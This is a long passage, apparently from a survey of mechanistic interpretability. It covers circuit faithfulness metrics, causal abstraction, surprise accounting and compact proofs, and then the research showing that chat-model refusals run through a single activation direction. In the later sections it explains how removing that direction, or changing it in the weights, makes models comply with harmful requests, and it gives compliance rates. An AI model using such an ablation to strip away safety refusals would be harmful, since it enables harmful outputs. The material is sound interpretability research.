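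The score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose that on two prompts the model's logit differences are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging first gives a score of 98%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 80% and 1,000%, for an average of 540%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. On a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference.

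When the ablation cut connections between heads instead of silencing whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

Part of this variation arises because the ablation sets the contrast class, so different ablations test explanations of different facts. Setting a head's output to zero removes the information that a name comes next, so a circuit can pass this test only if it includes whatever supplies that information. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences preserves the information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the ablation to the task the circuit is supposed to explain.

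Miller and colleagues confirmed the point with tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so that the correct circuit was known. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". In its transformer, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit if the test sets activations to zero, but not if it swaps in activations from another input. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers judged them by the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

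A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatic method used sentences about two people to find a GPT-2 circuit limited to 5% of the model's connections. The circuit's faithfulness score was 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. A score therefore describes a circuit together with a set of prompts, an ablation and an output measure.

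### Matching a simple causal model to a network

A circuit can reproduce a model's output even if no one knows what the circuit's parts compute. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement between outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's. Causal abstraction is one way to test the intermediate steps.

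Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start with two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules for computing them. The detailed model $L$ might be a neural network, and the coarse model $H$ a short algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, usually by grouping detailed variables and assigning each group a single coarse value. Another map, $\omega$, translates interventions. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

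$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, where $L_i$ is the detailed model after the intervention and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the resulting values of all its variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the coarse model.

We can check this on the toy model with three harm detectors. The detailed variables are the detectors $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ and the full text of the reply. The coarse variables are $R$, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and whether the model refuses. The map $\tau$ adds up the detectors to get $R$ and discards the wording of the reply.

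A request for a defamatory article makes only $d_3$ fire. If we force the detectors to $(0,1,0)$, the detailed model refuses and mentions fraud, which $\tau$ translates as "$R=1$, refuses". Translating the intervention first gives "set $R$ to 1", and the coarse model then refuses too. The two results agree for all eight settings of the detectors, because both models refuse exactly when the sum is at least 1.

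Some interventions have no translation into the coarse model. Switching off $d_1$ doesn't determine $R$, since the sum also depends on the other two detectors. The coarse model covers only interventions that set all three together, so it cannot predict what happens when someone disables the weapons detector alone.

The condition fails if we want to explain the reply's wording, because forcing the detectors to $(0,1,0)$ and forcing them to $(0,0,1)$ both translate into "set $R$ to 1" but produce different replies. It also fails if the network has the extra component $b$, which can trigger a refusal when $R$ is 0.

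### Partial matches and stronger ones

Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. They usually do this with interchange interventions, which take the activations that represent a coarse variable on one input and patch them into a run on another. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these runs in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

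This score also depends on the test set. Suppose $b$ fires on 30% of harmful requests and never on harmless ones. If we copy detector values only from harmless requests into harmful ones, the coarse model is right 70% of the time. If we draw both requests at random from a set that is half harmful, it is right 92.5% of the time, because $b$ does not affect the outcome in most pairs. We learn little from the higher figure about whether intervening on the detectors would stop refusals.

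An algorithm that matches a network imperfectly can still be the better explanation. If the network gives the wrong answer on one odd input, adding that exception to the algorithm could make the match perfect. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict more about new inputs. It also lets us describe the odd answer as a mistake, which the amended algorithm does not.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. The condition above compares the results of interventions on whole models, while the new mechanism-level version compares the models piece by piece. Each rule in the coarse model must correspond to an arrangement of rules in the detailed model that does the same job, up to translation. In the toy model, the rule "refuse if $R$ is at least 1" must match the machinery between the detectors and the reply, considered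 separately from whatever sets the detectors. Lorenz and Tull show that this amounts to extra conditions on how the coarse model groups the detailed variables, but they leave open how often typical abstractions meet them.

### The problem of flexible mappings

In the toy model, each coarse variable corresponds to a separate group of detailed ones. Trained networks usually spread information over many neurons, so researchers first express the activations in new coordinates. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Earlier work could not align groups of its neurons with an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal an alignment.

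A rotation is a linear change of coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits far more complicated mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, without a limit on the mapping's complexity and under mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and select an activation that gives the required output. Because the mapping itself computes the algorithm, the match reveals almost nothing about the network.

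The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but their experiments also included networks that did not. Using Pythia, a family of small language models, they tested an algorithm for choosing between two names. The algorithm's middle step records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. With linear mappings, it came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the model's performance.

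Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They say such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone can use the mapping to control the network. They treat explaining the network's behaviour as a separate matter, which they tie to predicting what the network will do on new inputs. Evidence from Sutter and colleagues supports this distinction, since their flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

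Geiger and colleagues' further argument, that the strange mappings are hard to find in practice, is only partly true. Sutter and colleagues couldn't get above about 50% accuracy for one algorithm, which copies its first input, but their mappings succeeded easily with others. High accuracy therefore means little without a limit on the mapping, a test on new kinds of input and a comparison with an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set the limit and advise researchers to decide case by case.

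### Counting the remaining surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has proposed a measure that charges for the complexity of an explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits, and a good explanation makes their sum small. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The surprise of the explanation measures how much about the network has to turn out a certain way for the explanation to hold. The other term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

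ARC works through an example with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all $2^8=256$ combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE. The surprise is one bit per input, or 256 bits.

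Someone then notices that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256\log_2(1/0.75)\approx106.25$ bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Where inputs enter the circuit, a NOT gate is present in one half exactly when it is absent from the matching position in the other. In later layers, the two halves have NOT gates in the same places. This pattern covers 15 pairs of positions and takes 15 bits to describe, which brings the length of the explanation to 16 bits. It implies that the halves tend to disagree, though the tendency weakens with each layer. By the final gate, the correlation between the halves is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%. The remaining surprise is about 91.17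 bits and the total is 107.17, which is hardly an improvement.

The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This covers seven pairs of gates and takes 7 more bits to specify. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the output must be TRUE as well. This leaves no remaining surprise, and the total is 23 bits.

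We can apply the same method to a coarser fact, that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. With 256 inputs, this allows at most two exceptions. There are $1+256+32{,}640=32{,}897$ ways to have no more than two, so the surprise without an explanation falls by $\log_2 32{,}897\approx15$ bits. The totals are:

| Explanation | Cost | Total for "TRUE on every input" | Total for "TRUE on at least 99%" |
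|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 241.0 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 107.25 | 95.4 |
| OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 107.17 | 95.8 |
| All three patterns | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The full explanation is still by far the best. Someone who had tested only a sample of inputs and was confident of the 99% figure could look for the explanation with the lowest total and discover that the circuit has no exceptions. The NOT pattern, however, slightly reduces the total for the stricter fact but slightly increases it for the coarser one, unless it is combined with the AND and OR pattern.

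The result is different for a much coarser fact, such as "TRUE on at least three-quarters of inputs". Without an explanation, the surprise is about 52 bits. Noting the OR gate takes one bit and leaves about one bit of surprise, for a total of about 2, while the full explanation still takes 23. An account that ignores nearly the whole circuit therefore explains this fact better, even though it would poorly explain why the output is always TRUE.

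These totals depend on what else the circuit could have been. The OR gate adds one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely and no other gate was possible. For a language model, there is no agreed list of alternatives, so the bits are much harder to count. Surprise accounting also doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists. If a network has memorised a set of facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as its explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

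### Proofs that use an explanation

In the logic circuit, the best explanation amounts to a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations of small neural networks into proofs as well. They trained 151 transformers from different random starts to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLPs. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

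The models all solve the task in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

A proof in this study guarantees that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. Gross and colleagues judged each proof by how much computation it needed and how close its guarantee came to the true accuracy. Anything the proof does not explain has to take its worst possible value, whereas an ordinary ablation might set it to an average. They wrote 102 proof strategies, including these:

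| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also group smaller numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The first proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which requires no understanding of how the model works. The second splits the model into a path that sets attention, a path that copies numbers and a direct path that bypasses the attention head. It uses this structure to show that if the model is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied ones. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

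The third proof uses more of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest receive little attention, so the proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst member every time. It needs one-sixteenth as much computation as the second proof, but the guarantee drops to 70.2%.

Better understanding can also improve the guarantee without lengthening the proof. A quick way to bound a sum of two terms is to add their separate worst cases, even if no single input produces both. When one term hardly varies with some part of the input, the proof can add that term's average to the other term and take a separate worst case only for the small remainder. This roughly doubled the guarantee, from 34.9% to 70.2%. Gross and colleagues also compared models using proofs of the same type, and found that models better fitted by the simplified description of attention tended to get stronger guarantees. The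 relationship was moderate, explaining about 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

Gross and colleagues stopped making progress when they reached what they call structureless noise. The rule that larger numbers get more attention accounts for nearly all of the table of attention scores. The table's main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so simplifying the table introduces only a small error. But the model produces the table by multiplying several matrices, and calculating the full product takes a lot of computation. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

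ARC concludes that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction, including ones nobody has reason to expect. It prefers heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure unless someone has pointed it out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, although nobody has proved it. For the largest-number task, a heuristic explanation by Gabriel Wu gave estimates much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs did, but without a guarantee. In the toy model of refusal, a heuristic explanation would assume that the hidden component $b$ does not exist, and would be wrong until someone found it.

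*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any causal account of a network, since they reward both accuracy and simplicity. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have also obtained useful guarantees for other small transformers, trained on modular addition (which works like adding hours on a clock) and on more general group operations. More detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. But people wrote all these proofs by hand, and the 2026 paper identifies that labour as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

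## The single refusal direction

The best-known account of refusal in chat models began as a search for a circuit. It relies on interventions rather than proofs, because nobody can check a model with billions of parameters on every possible request.

### From a circuit to a bottleneck

In 2023, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso looked for the parts of Llama-2-7b-chat that make it refuse. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that began "Tell me how to make a" and differed only in the object, such as a bomb or a pie. They patched activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones. To measure refusal, they subtracted the logit for "Sure" from the logit for "Sorry".

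Arditi and Obeso singled out six attention heads. Patching only those heads, at one template token, pushed the model towards refusing to explain how to make a pie, and doubling their contribution produced explicit refusals. The replies were still about pies, so the patch had made the request look harmful without changing its subject. But when Arditi and Obeso tried to suppress refusal through the same heads, the model still refused harmful requests, so it could also refuse without them.

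By the following spring the team had grown but had not found a satisfying circuit. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in an online post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that activation patching and related methods had given them only the rough outlines of a circuit and little insight into refusal. In a later comment on the post, the project's supervisor described the single direction as "a fallback idea".

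The team's new idea was to look for a feature, meaning a property that the network represents, rather than for individual heads and neurons. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests lead the model to represent the same intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is in the residual stream. The feature would then be a bottleneck that every route from a harmful request to a refusal passes through, though many computations might lead into it and many might follow from it.

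The hypothesis makes two predictions:

- Removing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests.
- Adding the feature should make the model refuse harmless requests.

Removing a feature is a stricter test of whether it is a bottleneck than adding it. A feature on one of several routes to refusal could produce refusals when added, as the six heads did, but if it were removed, the model could still refuse through the other routes.

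A bottleneck may also be easier to find than the circuit that feeds it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced the refusal signal in the open model OLMo-3-7B to the attention heads that write it. On a measure of how specifically each head contributes to the signal, the top head accounted for 11.7% of the total, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. In a model like this, a search for a few heads responsible for refusal would find only part of the circuit.

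### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues published the full study at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later in 2024. For each model they started with 128 harmful requests from four safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They ran the model on all of them and recorded the residual stream at every layer $l$ and at every template position $i$ after the request. They then averaged the activations for each class and took the difference:

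$$\mu_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}}x_i^{(l)}(t),\qquad \nu_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}}x_i^{(l)}(t),\qquad r_i^{(l)}=\mu_i^{(l)}-\nu_i^{(l)}.$$

Averaging dilutes the details of individual requests and keeps what generally distinguishes one class from the other. The harmful and harmless requests came from separate datasets, unlike the paired prompts in XSTest, and a typical harmless request was to rewrite a sentence in the negative. Any consistent difference in topic or style, as well as harmfulness, could therefore have contributed to $r$.

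The calculation gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, so it had 160 candidates. To compare them cheaply, Arditi and colleagues looked only at the first token of the reply. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and converted the total $P$ into log-odds:

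$$\text{refusal metric}=\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A score of zero means the model is as likely to open with one of these tokens as not. From the candidates that met three conditions, the researchers chose the one whose removal gave the lowest average score on 32 harmful validation requests. Adding the candidate had to raise the average score on 32 harmless requests above zero. Removing it had to leave the next-token probabilities on harmless requests almost unchanged, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.1. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

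The limit on layers excludes directions close to the output, which may represent little more than the word "I". Removing such a direction would prevent refusals by blocking their opening word, but it would explain little about why the model refuses.

For Llama-3 8B, the best vector came from layer 12, at the marker that closes the user's turn. Removing it lowered the average score on harmful requests to −9.7, which corresponds to a 0.006% chance of opening with a refusal token. Adding it raised the average on harmless requests to 7.7, or a chance of about 99.95%. In Llama-3 70B, removal worked nearly as well, but addition gave an average score of only 0.126, or about 53%, which barely met the condition.

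### Removing it and adding it

Let $\hat r$ be the chosen vector $r$ divided by its length. To remove the direction, Arditi and colleagues measured how far each activation $x$ extends along $\hat r$ and subtracted that part:

$$x' = x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}x.$$

They did this at every token position, before and after the attention step of every layer. If one component wrote to the direction, the next could not read it. To induce refusal, they added the full vector at every position, but only at the layer it came from:

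$$x^{(l)\prime}=x^{(l)}+r^{(l)}.$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates. If harmful requests average $(10,5)$ and harmless ones $(4,-3)$, then $r=(6,8)$, which has length 10, and $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. A harmful request at $(11,3)$ extends $0.6\times 11+0.8\times 3=9$ units along $\hat r$, and removing that component moves it to $(5.6,-4.2)$. A harmless request at $(4,-3)$ extends 0 units, so removal doesn't move it. Adding $r$ moves it to $(10,5)$, the harmful average.

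Subtracting $r$ would also prevent refusals, but it would move the harmless request to $(-2,-11)$, far from both averages. Subtraction caused the same problem in Llama-3 8B. Removal and subtraction each reduced refusals to 1%, but subtraction raised the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) on its ordinary replies to harmless requests from 0.195 to 0.441, while removal raised it only to 0.213.

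Removal does so little damage in the example because harmless requests have no component along $\hat r$. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that nothing guarantees this. If harmless requests normally have a component of 3, setting it to zero puts the model in an unfamiliar state. They proposed setting the component to its harmless average instead, and then adding a chosen multiple $\alpha$ of $r$:

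$$x' = x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}x+\hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T}\nu+\alpha r.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the component its average value for harmless requests, and $\alpha=1$ gives it the average for harmful ones. The correction mattered most for Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Removing the component without the correction made the model produce strings of digits and broken words. With the correction, it replied coherently and stopped refusing.

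### What changed and what stayed the same

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench dataset with the direction removed, and 100 harmless requests from Alpaca with it added. The researchers had used none of these requests to find or choose the direction.

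Both predictions held across the models, though more strongly in some than others. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction reduced the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the vector made Gemma 7B refuse to list present continuous verbs, with a reply that described doing so as illegal and unethical.

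The two scores for Llama-3 8B also show that at least 14 of the 100 replies were safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. Llama-3 70B, with the direction removed, cheerfully offered to help when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, but then explained why it is round. The intervention therefore explains the disappearance of refusal phrases more completely than the appearance of harmful content.

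Arditi and colleagues asked the altered Llama-3 8B to repeat a sentence it had previously used to refuse a request, and it did so word for word. This is evidence that removing the direction did not work by preventing the model from writing its stock refusal phrases.

The models kept most of their general abilities, with an average drop below 1% across five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Llama-3 70B, for example, went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

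But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, but the altered version suggested reasons for the secrecy, such as preventing panic. The direction may therefore affect a somewhat broader kind of resistance to the user, which includes correcting a loaded question as well as refusing to answer it.

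### What the direction explains

The direction explains why these models refused the test requests rather than answering them. It separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the models' behaviour changed when researchers altered only the component along it. It also explains how requests about fraud, malware and harassment can all lead to refusal. Although the models may have processed these requests differently, each request produced a large component along this direction, and removing that component stopped most of the refusals.

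The account does not explain finer facts, such as why Llama-3 offered to help with something else after declining to defame a president. It also leaves some coarse facts unexplained, such as why one model refuses the harmless request about blowing up a balloon and another answers it. To explain this difference, we would need to know how each model computes the component along $\hat r$.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this gap. Apart from a short study of a few attention heads in their smallest model, they did not investigate how the direction arises from the text of a request or how it leads to the text of a refusal. They called their paper an existence proof and said there were probably better ways to extract the direction.

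Marshall and colleagues developed a method that sets the component along $\hat r$ at one layer to a chosen value, $\alpha$, whatever the prompt. If nothing else affected refusal, a model would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often at any given $\alpha$. In Llama-3 8B, the two refusal rates were close when $\alpha$ was about −0.5 or 1.5, slightly outside the normal range. They were further apart at the ordinary averages of 0 and 1, so something besides the measured component still influenced refusal at those more typical values. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be imperfect, or that removing it may not erase all the relevant information.

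### Refusal, harm or danger?

Arditi and colleagues warned that the "refusal direction" might instead represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name. A model could stop refusing because it had lost the signal to refuse, or because it no longer represented requests as harmful.

Base models, which have had only pretraining, do not refuse harmful requests by default. Yet in four of them, Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests produced activations closely aligned with the refusal direction from the matching chat model, while harmless requests did not. The direction therefore probably does not represent a decision to refuse in base models. Arditi and colleagues concluded that later training had given an existing representation a new use.

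Reblitz-Richardson reached a different conclusion about OLMo-3-7B. The directions extracted from the base and chat models had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Unrelated directions with similar statistics rarely exceeded 0.07, so the base model had a weak precursor at most. The studies used different models and asked different questions. A base model's activations can differ along the chat model's direction even if they differ mainly along another. The base-model result therefore supports the idea that a partial precursor of the refusal direction exists before safety training, but not that the fully formed direction does.

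Another clue suggests that the direction acts as a trigger for refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed the altered Llama-3 8B a list of five requests and asked which it should accept. It rejected the same three harmful requests as the original model, although its reasons were muddled. For example, it said it would reject a request about making a weapon because this was a factual question that did not call for creativity. The result suggests that removing the direction left some information about which requests are unacceptable, but it is a single example, and the model may only have been repeating what it had learned to say about itself.

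The direction also seems to be separate from knowledge of dangerous subjects. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) removed a refusal direction from a model and tested it on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. On multiple-choice questions, the removal hardly changed the probability of choosing the correct letter. On open-ended questions that the model usually refused, it made a refusal less likely.

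### Refusing without the direction

The 2024 paper itself contains the clearest evidence against a complete bottleneck. Many chat models receive a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's request. Llama-2's default system prompt instructs the model to be safe and avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant.

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, here through an equivalent permanent change to the weights, and gave the models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. A classifier then judged whether each reply did what the request asked. The table gives the percentage of harmful compliance:

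| Model | Unaltered, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2 7B gave about 36 harmful replies with the system prompt and 127 without it. The direction was missing in both conditions, so the prompt must have reduced harmful compliance by 57 percentage points through something else in the model. The prompt acts like the hidden component $b$ in the toy model, which could trigger a refusal even when the known signal was zero.

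With the system prompt, removing the direction raised harmful compliance from zero to 22.6% in Llama-2 7B, but by only 4.4 points in the 70B model. A researcher who tested the 70B model under only one condition might have concluded that the direction had little to do with its safety (with the default prompt) or that it was nearly the whole explanation (without a system prompt).

The other route is less well understood. Llama-2 may have followed the instruction to avoid harmful content, much as it would follow an instruction to answer in French. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction using templates with no system prompt, so the prompt may instead shift the refusal signal onto a slightly different direction. The scores also measure harmful compliance rather than refusal, so some of the safe replies may have been evasive or useless without declining anything. On any of these readings,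 part of what keeps Llama-2 safe lies outside the direction they found.

Arditi and colleagues first suspected that the explicit safety rules in Llama-2's system prompt caused the difference. But giving that prompt to the altered Qwen models hardly changed harmful compliance, which went from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model. They then tried 12 different system prompts on the 7B model from each family. Harmful compliance averaged 30.0% in Llama-2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% in Qwen (5.9 points). The wording of the prompt therefore cannot explain the result by itself. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general, so the account works for Qwen with or without a system prompt, but for Llama-2 only without one.

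### The bottleneck in later models

Evidence for the bottleneck hypothesis is mixed in newer models. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the removal test on held-out harmful requests. Refusals fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The result for Llama-3.1 is weaker evidence for another route than it looks, because Reblitz-Richardson changed only one layer. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the network, which prevented later layers from restoring it. Removing the direction from Llama-3.1 also lowered accuracy on 48 questions of moral judgment from 75% to 60%, a side effect that did not appear in the other two models. Removing random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Llama-3.1 apparently also uses information in this direction to make moral judgments.

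The hypothesis failed in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it replies. Removing a direction measured at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals, and removing one measured at the last token of the reasoning reversed none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole chain of reasoning stopped 88% of refusals, but only because the output became incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that no single direction acts as a bottleneck for refusal in GPT-OSS-20B.

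## What happens before and after the refusal signal

Even in models where one direction controls refusal, that direction is only part of a longer process. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) divides this process into three stages. The early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, the middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers use this signal to produce a refusal if it is strong enough. The single-direction account covers only the second stage. Researchers have since studied the other two, though often in different models and with different measures of refusal.

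### Detecting harm

Lee and colleagues looked for early causes of the refusal signal in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model from Google. They calculated how small changes to the activations in layer 5 would alter the component along the refusal direction in layer 15. They then picked the sparse autoencoder latents that would raise that component most.

One prompt asked for a strategy for hugging a person. The top latents for this prompt included ones for sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The model normally answers this prompt, but when the researchers added the sexual-content latent at the prompt's tokens, it refused to generate "sexually explicit content". Adding a latent for infectious disease made the model refuse a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and adding one for scams made it respond to a question about getting paid by a client by refusing to help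 with fraud.

These latents help explain the wording of a refusal, which the refusal direction alone does not. Adding the refusal direction to the hugging prompt produced general remarks about consent and culture, while each latent produced a refusal about its own subject, much like the individual detectors in the toy model.

The experiment shows how a model could refuse a harmless request by reading an innocent word as a harmful one. It doesn't show that ordinary over-refusals arise this way, because Gemma answered all three prompts until the researchers intervened. They also wrote the prompts to be close to the border between refusal and compliance, and chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

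In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar process in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe latents for specific dangers, such as mixing bleach and ammonia, that feed into a general latent for harmful requests, which promotes refusal. They concluded that the model learns about specific harms in pretraining and combines them into the general latent during later training. If so, "the request is harmful" describes something inside the model and doesn't merely group unrelated causes, as "a stone or a sonic boom" does. However, they traced these connections in a more readable substitute network, so each connection remains a hypothesis about Claude until someone tests it in the original model.

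Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a similar chain in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found the latents that mattered most for refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. They called the latents that appeared in all seven categories refusal latents, and the others harm latents. Suppressing the harm latents reduced the activity of the refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of latents 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%.

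This is good evidence that latents for specific harms drive more general ones. But Yeo and colleagues label latents by how many categories share them, and a latent for harm in general would also appear in all seven. They would have counted Anthropic's general harmful-request latent as a refusal latent, so their test can't separate a general judgment of harm from a decision to refuse.

### Heads that carry the signal

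Latents show what a model represents, but not which parts of the model move that information to where the reply begins. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for those parts in six chat models. They used 51 pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair differing by one word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model.

Chu and colleagues define detection heads as the attention heads whose attention from the last prompt position to the changed word rises most when that word is harmful. Refusal heads write along a refusal direction while the model generates its reply. Chu and colleagues also identified "safety neurons", MLP neurons that write along the same direction. Removing the detection heads or the safety neurons weakened the refusal heads' contribution, while removing random heads or neurons had little effect.

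A head could meet the definition of a detection head without detecting harm, because "bomb" might attract attention simply as a striking word. The more informative test is therefore what happens when the heads' outputs change. Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts in a pair, and measured how much of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution this closed:

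| Model | Harmless output copied into harmful run | Harmful output copied into harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In every model, the detection heads added more of the signal to a harmless run than their loss removed from a harmful one, probably because other parts of the model also detect the harm and maintain the signal. In Llama-3, those other parts seem to maintain nearly all of the signal. The percentages measure the refusal heads' output, though, not how often the model would have changed its reply.

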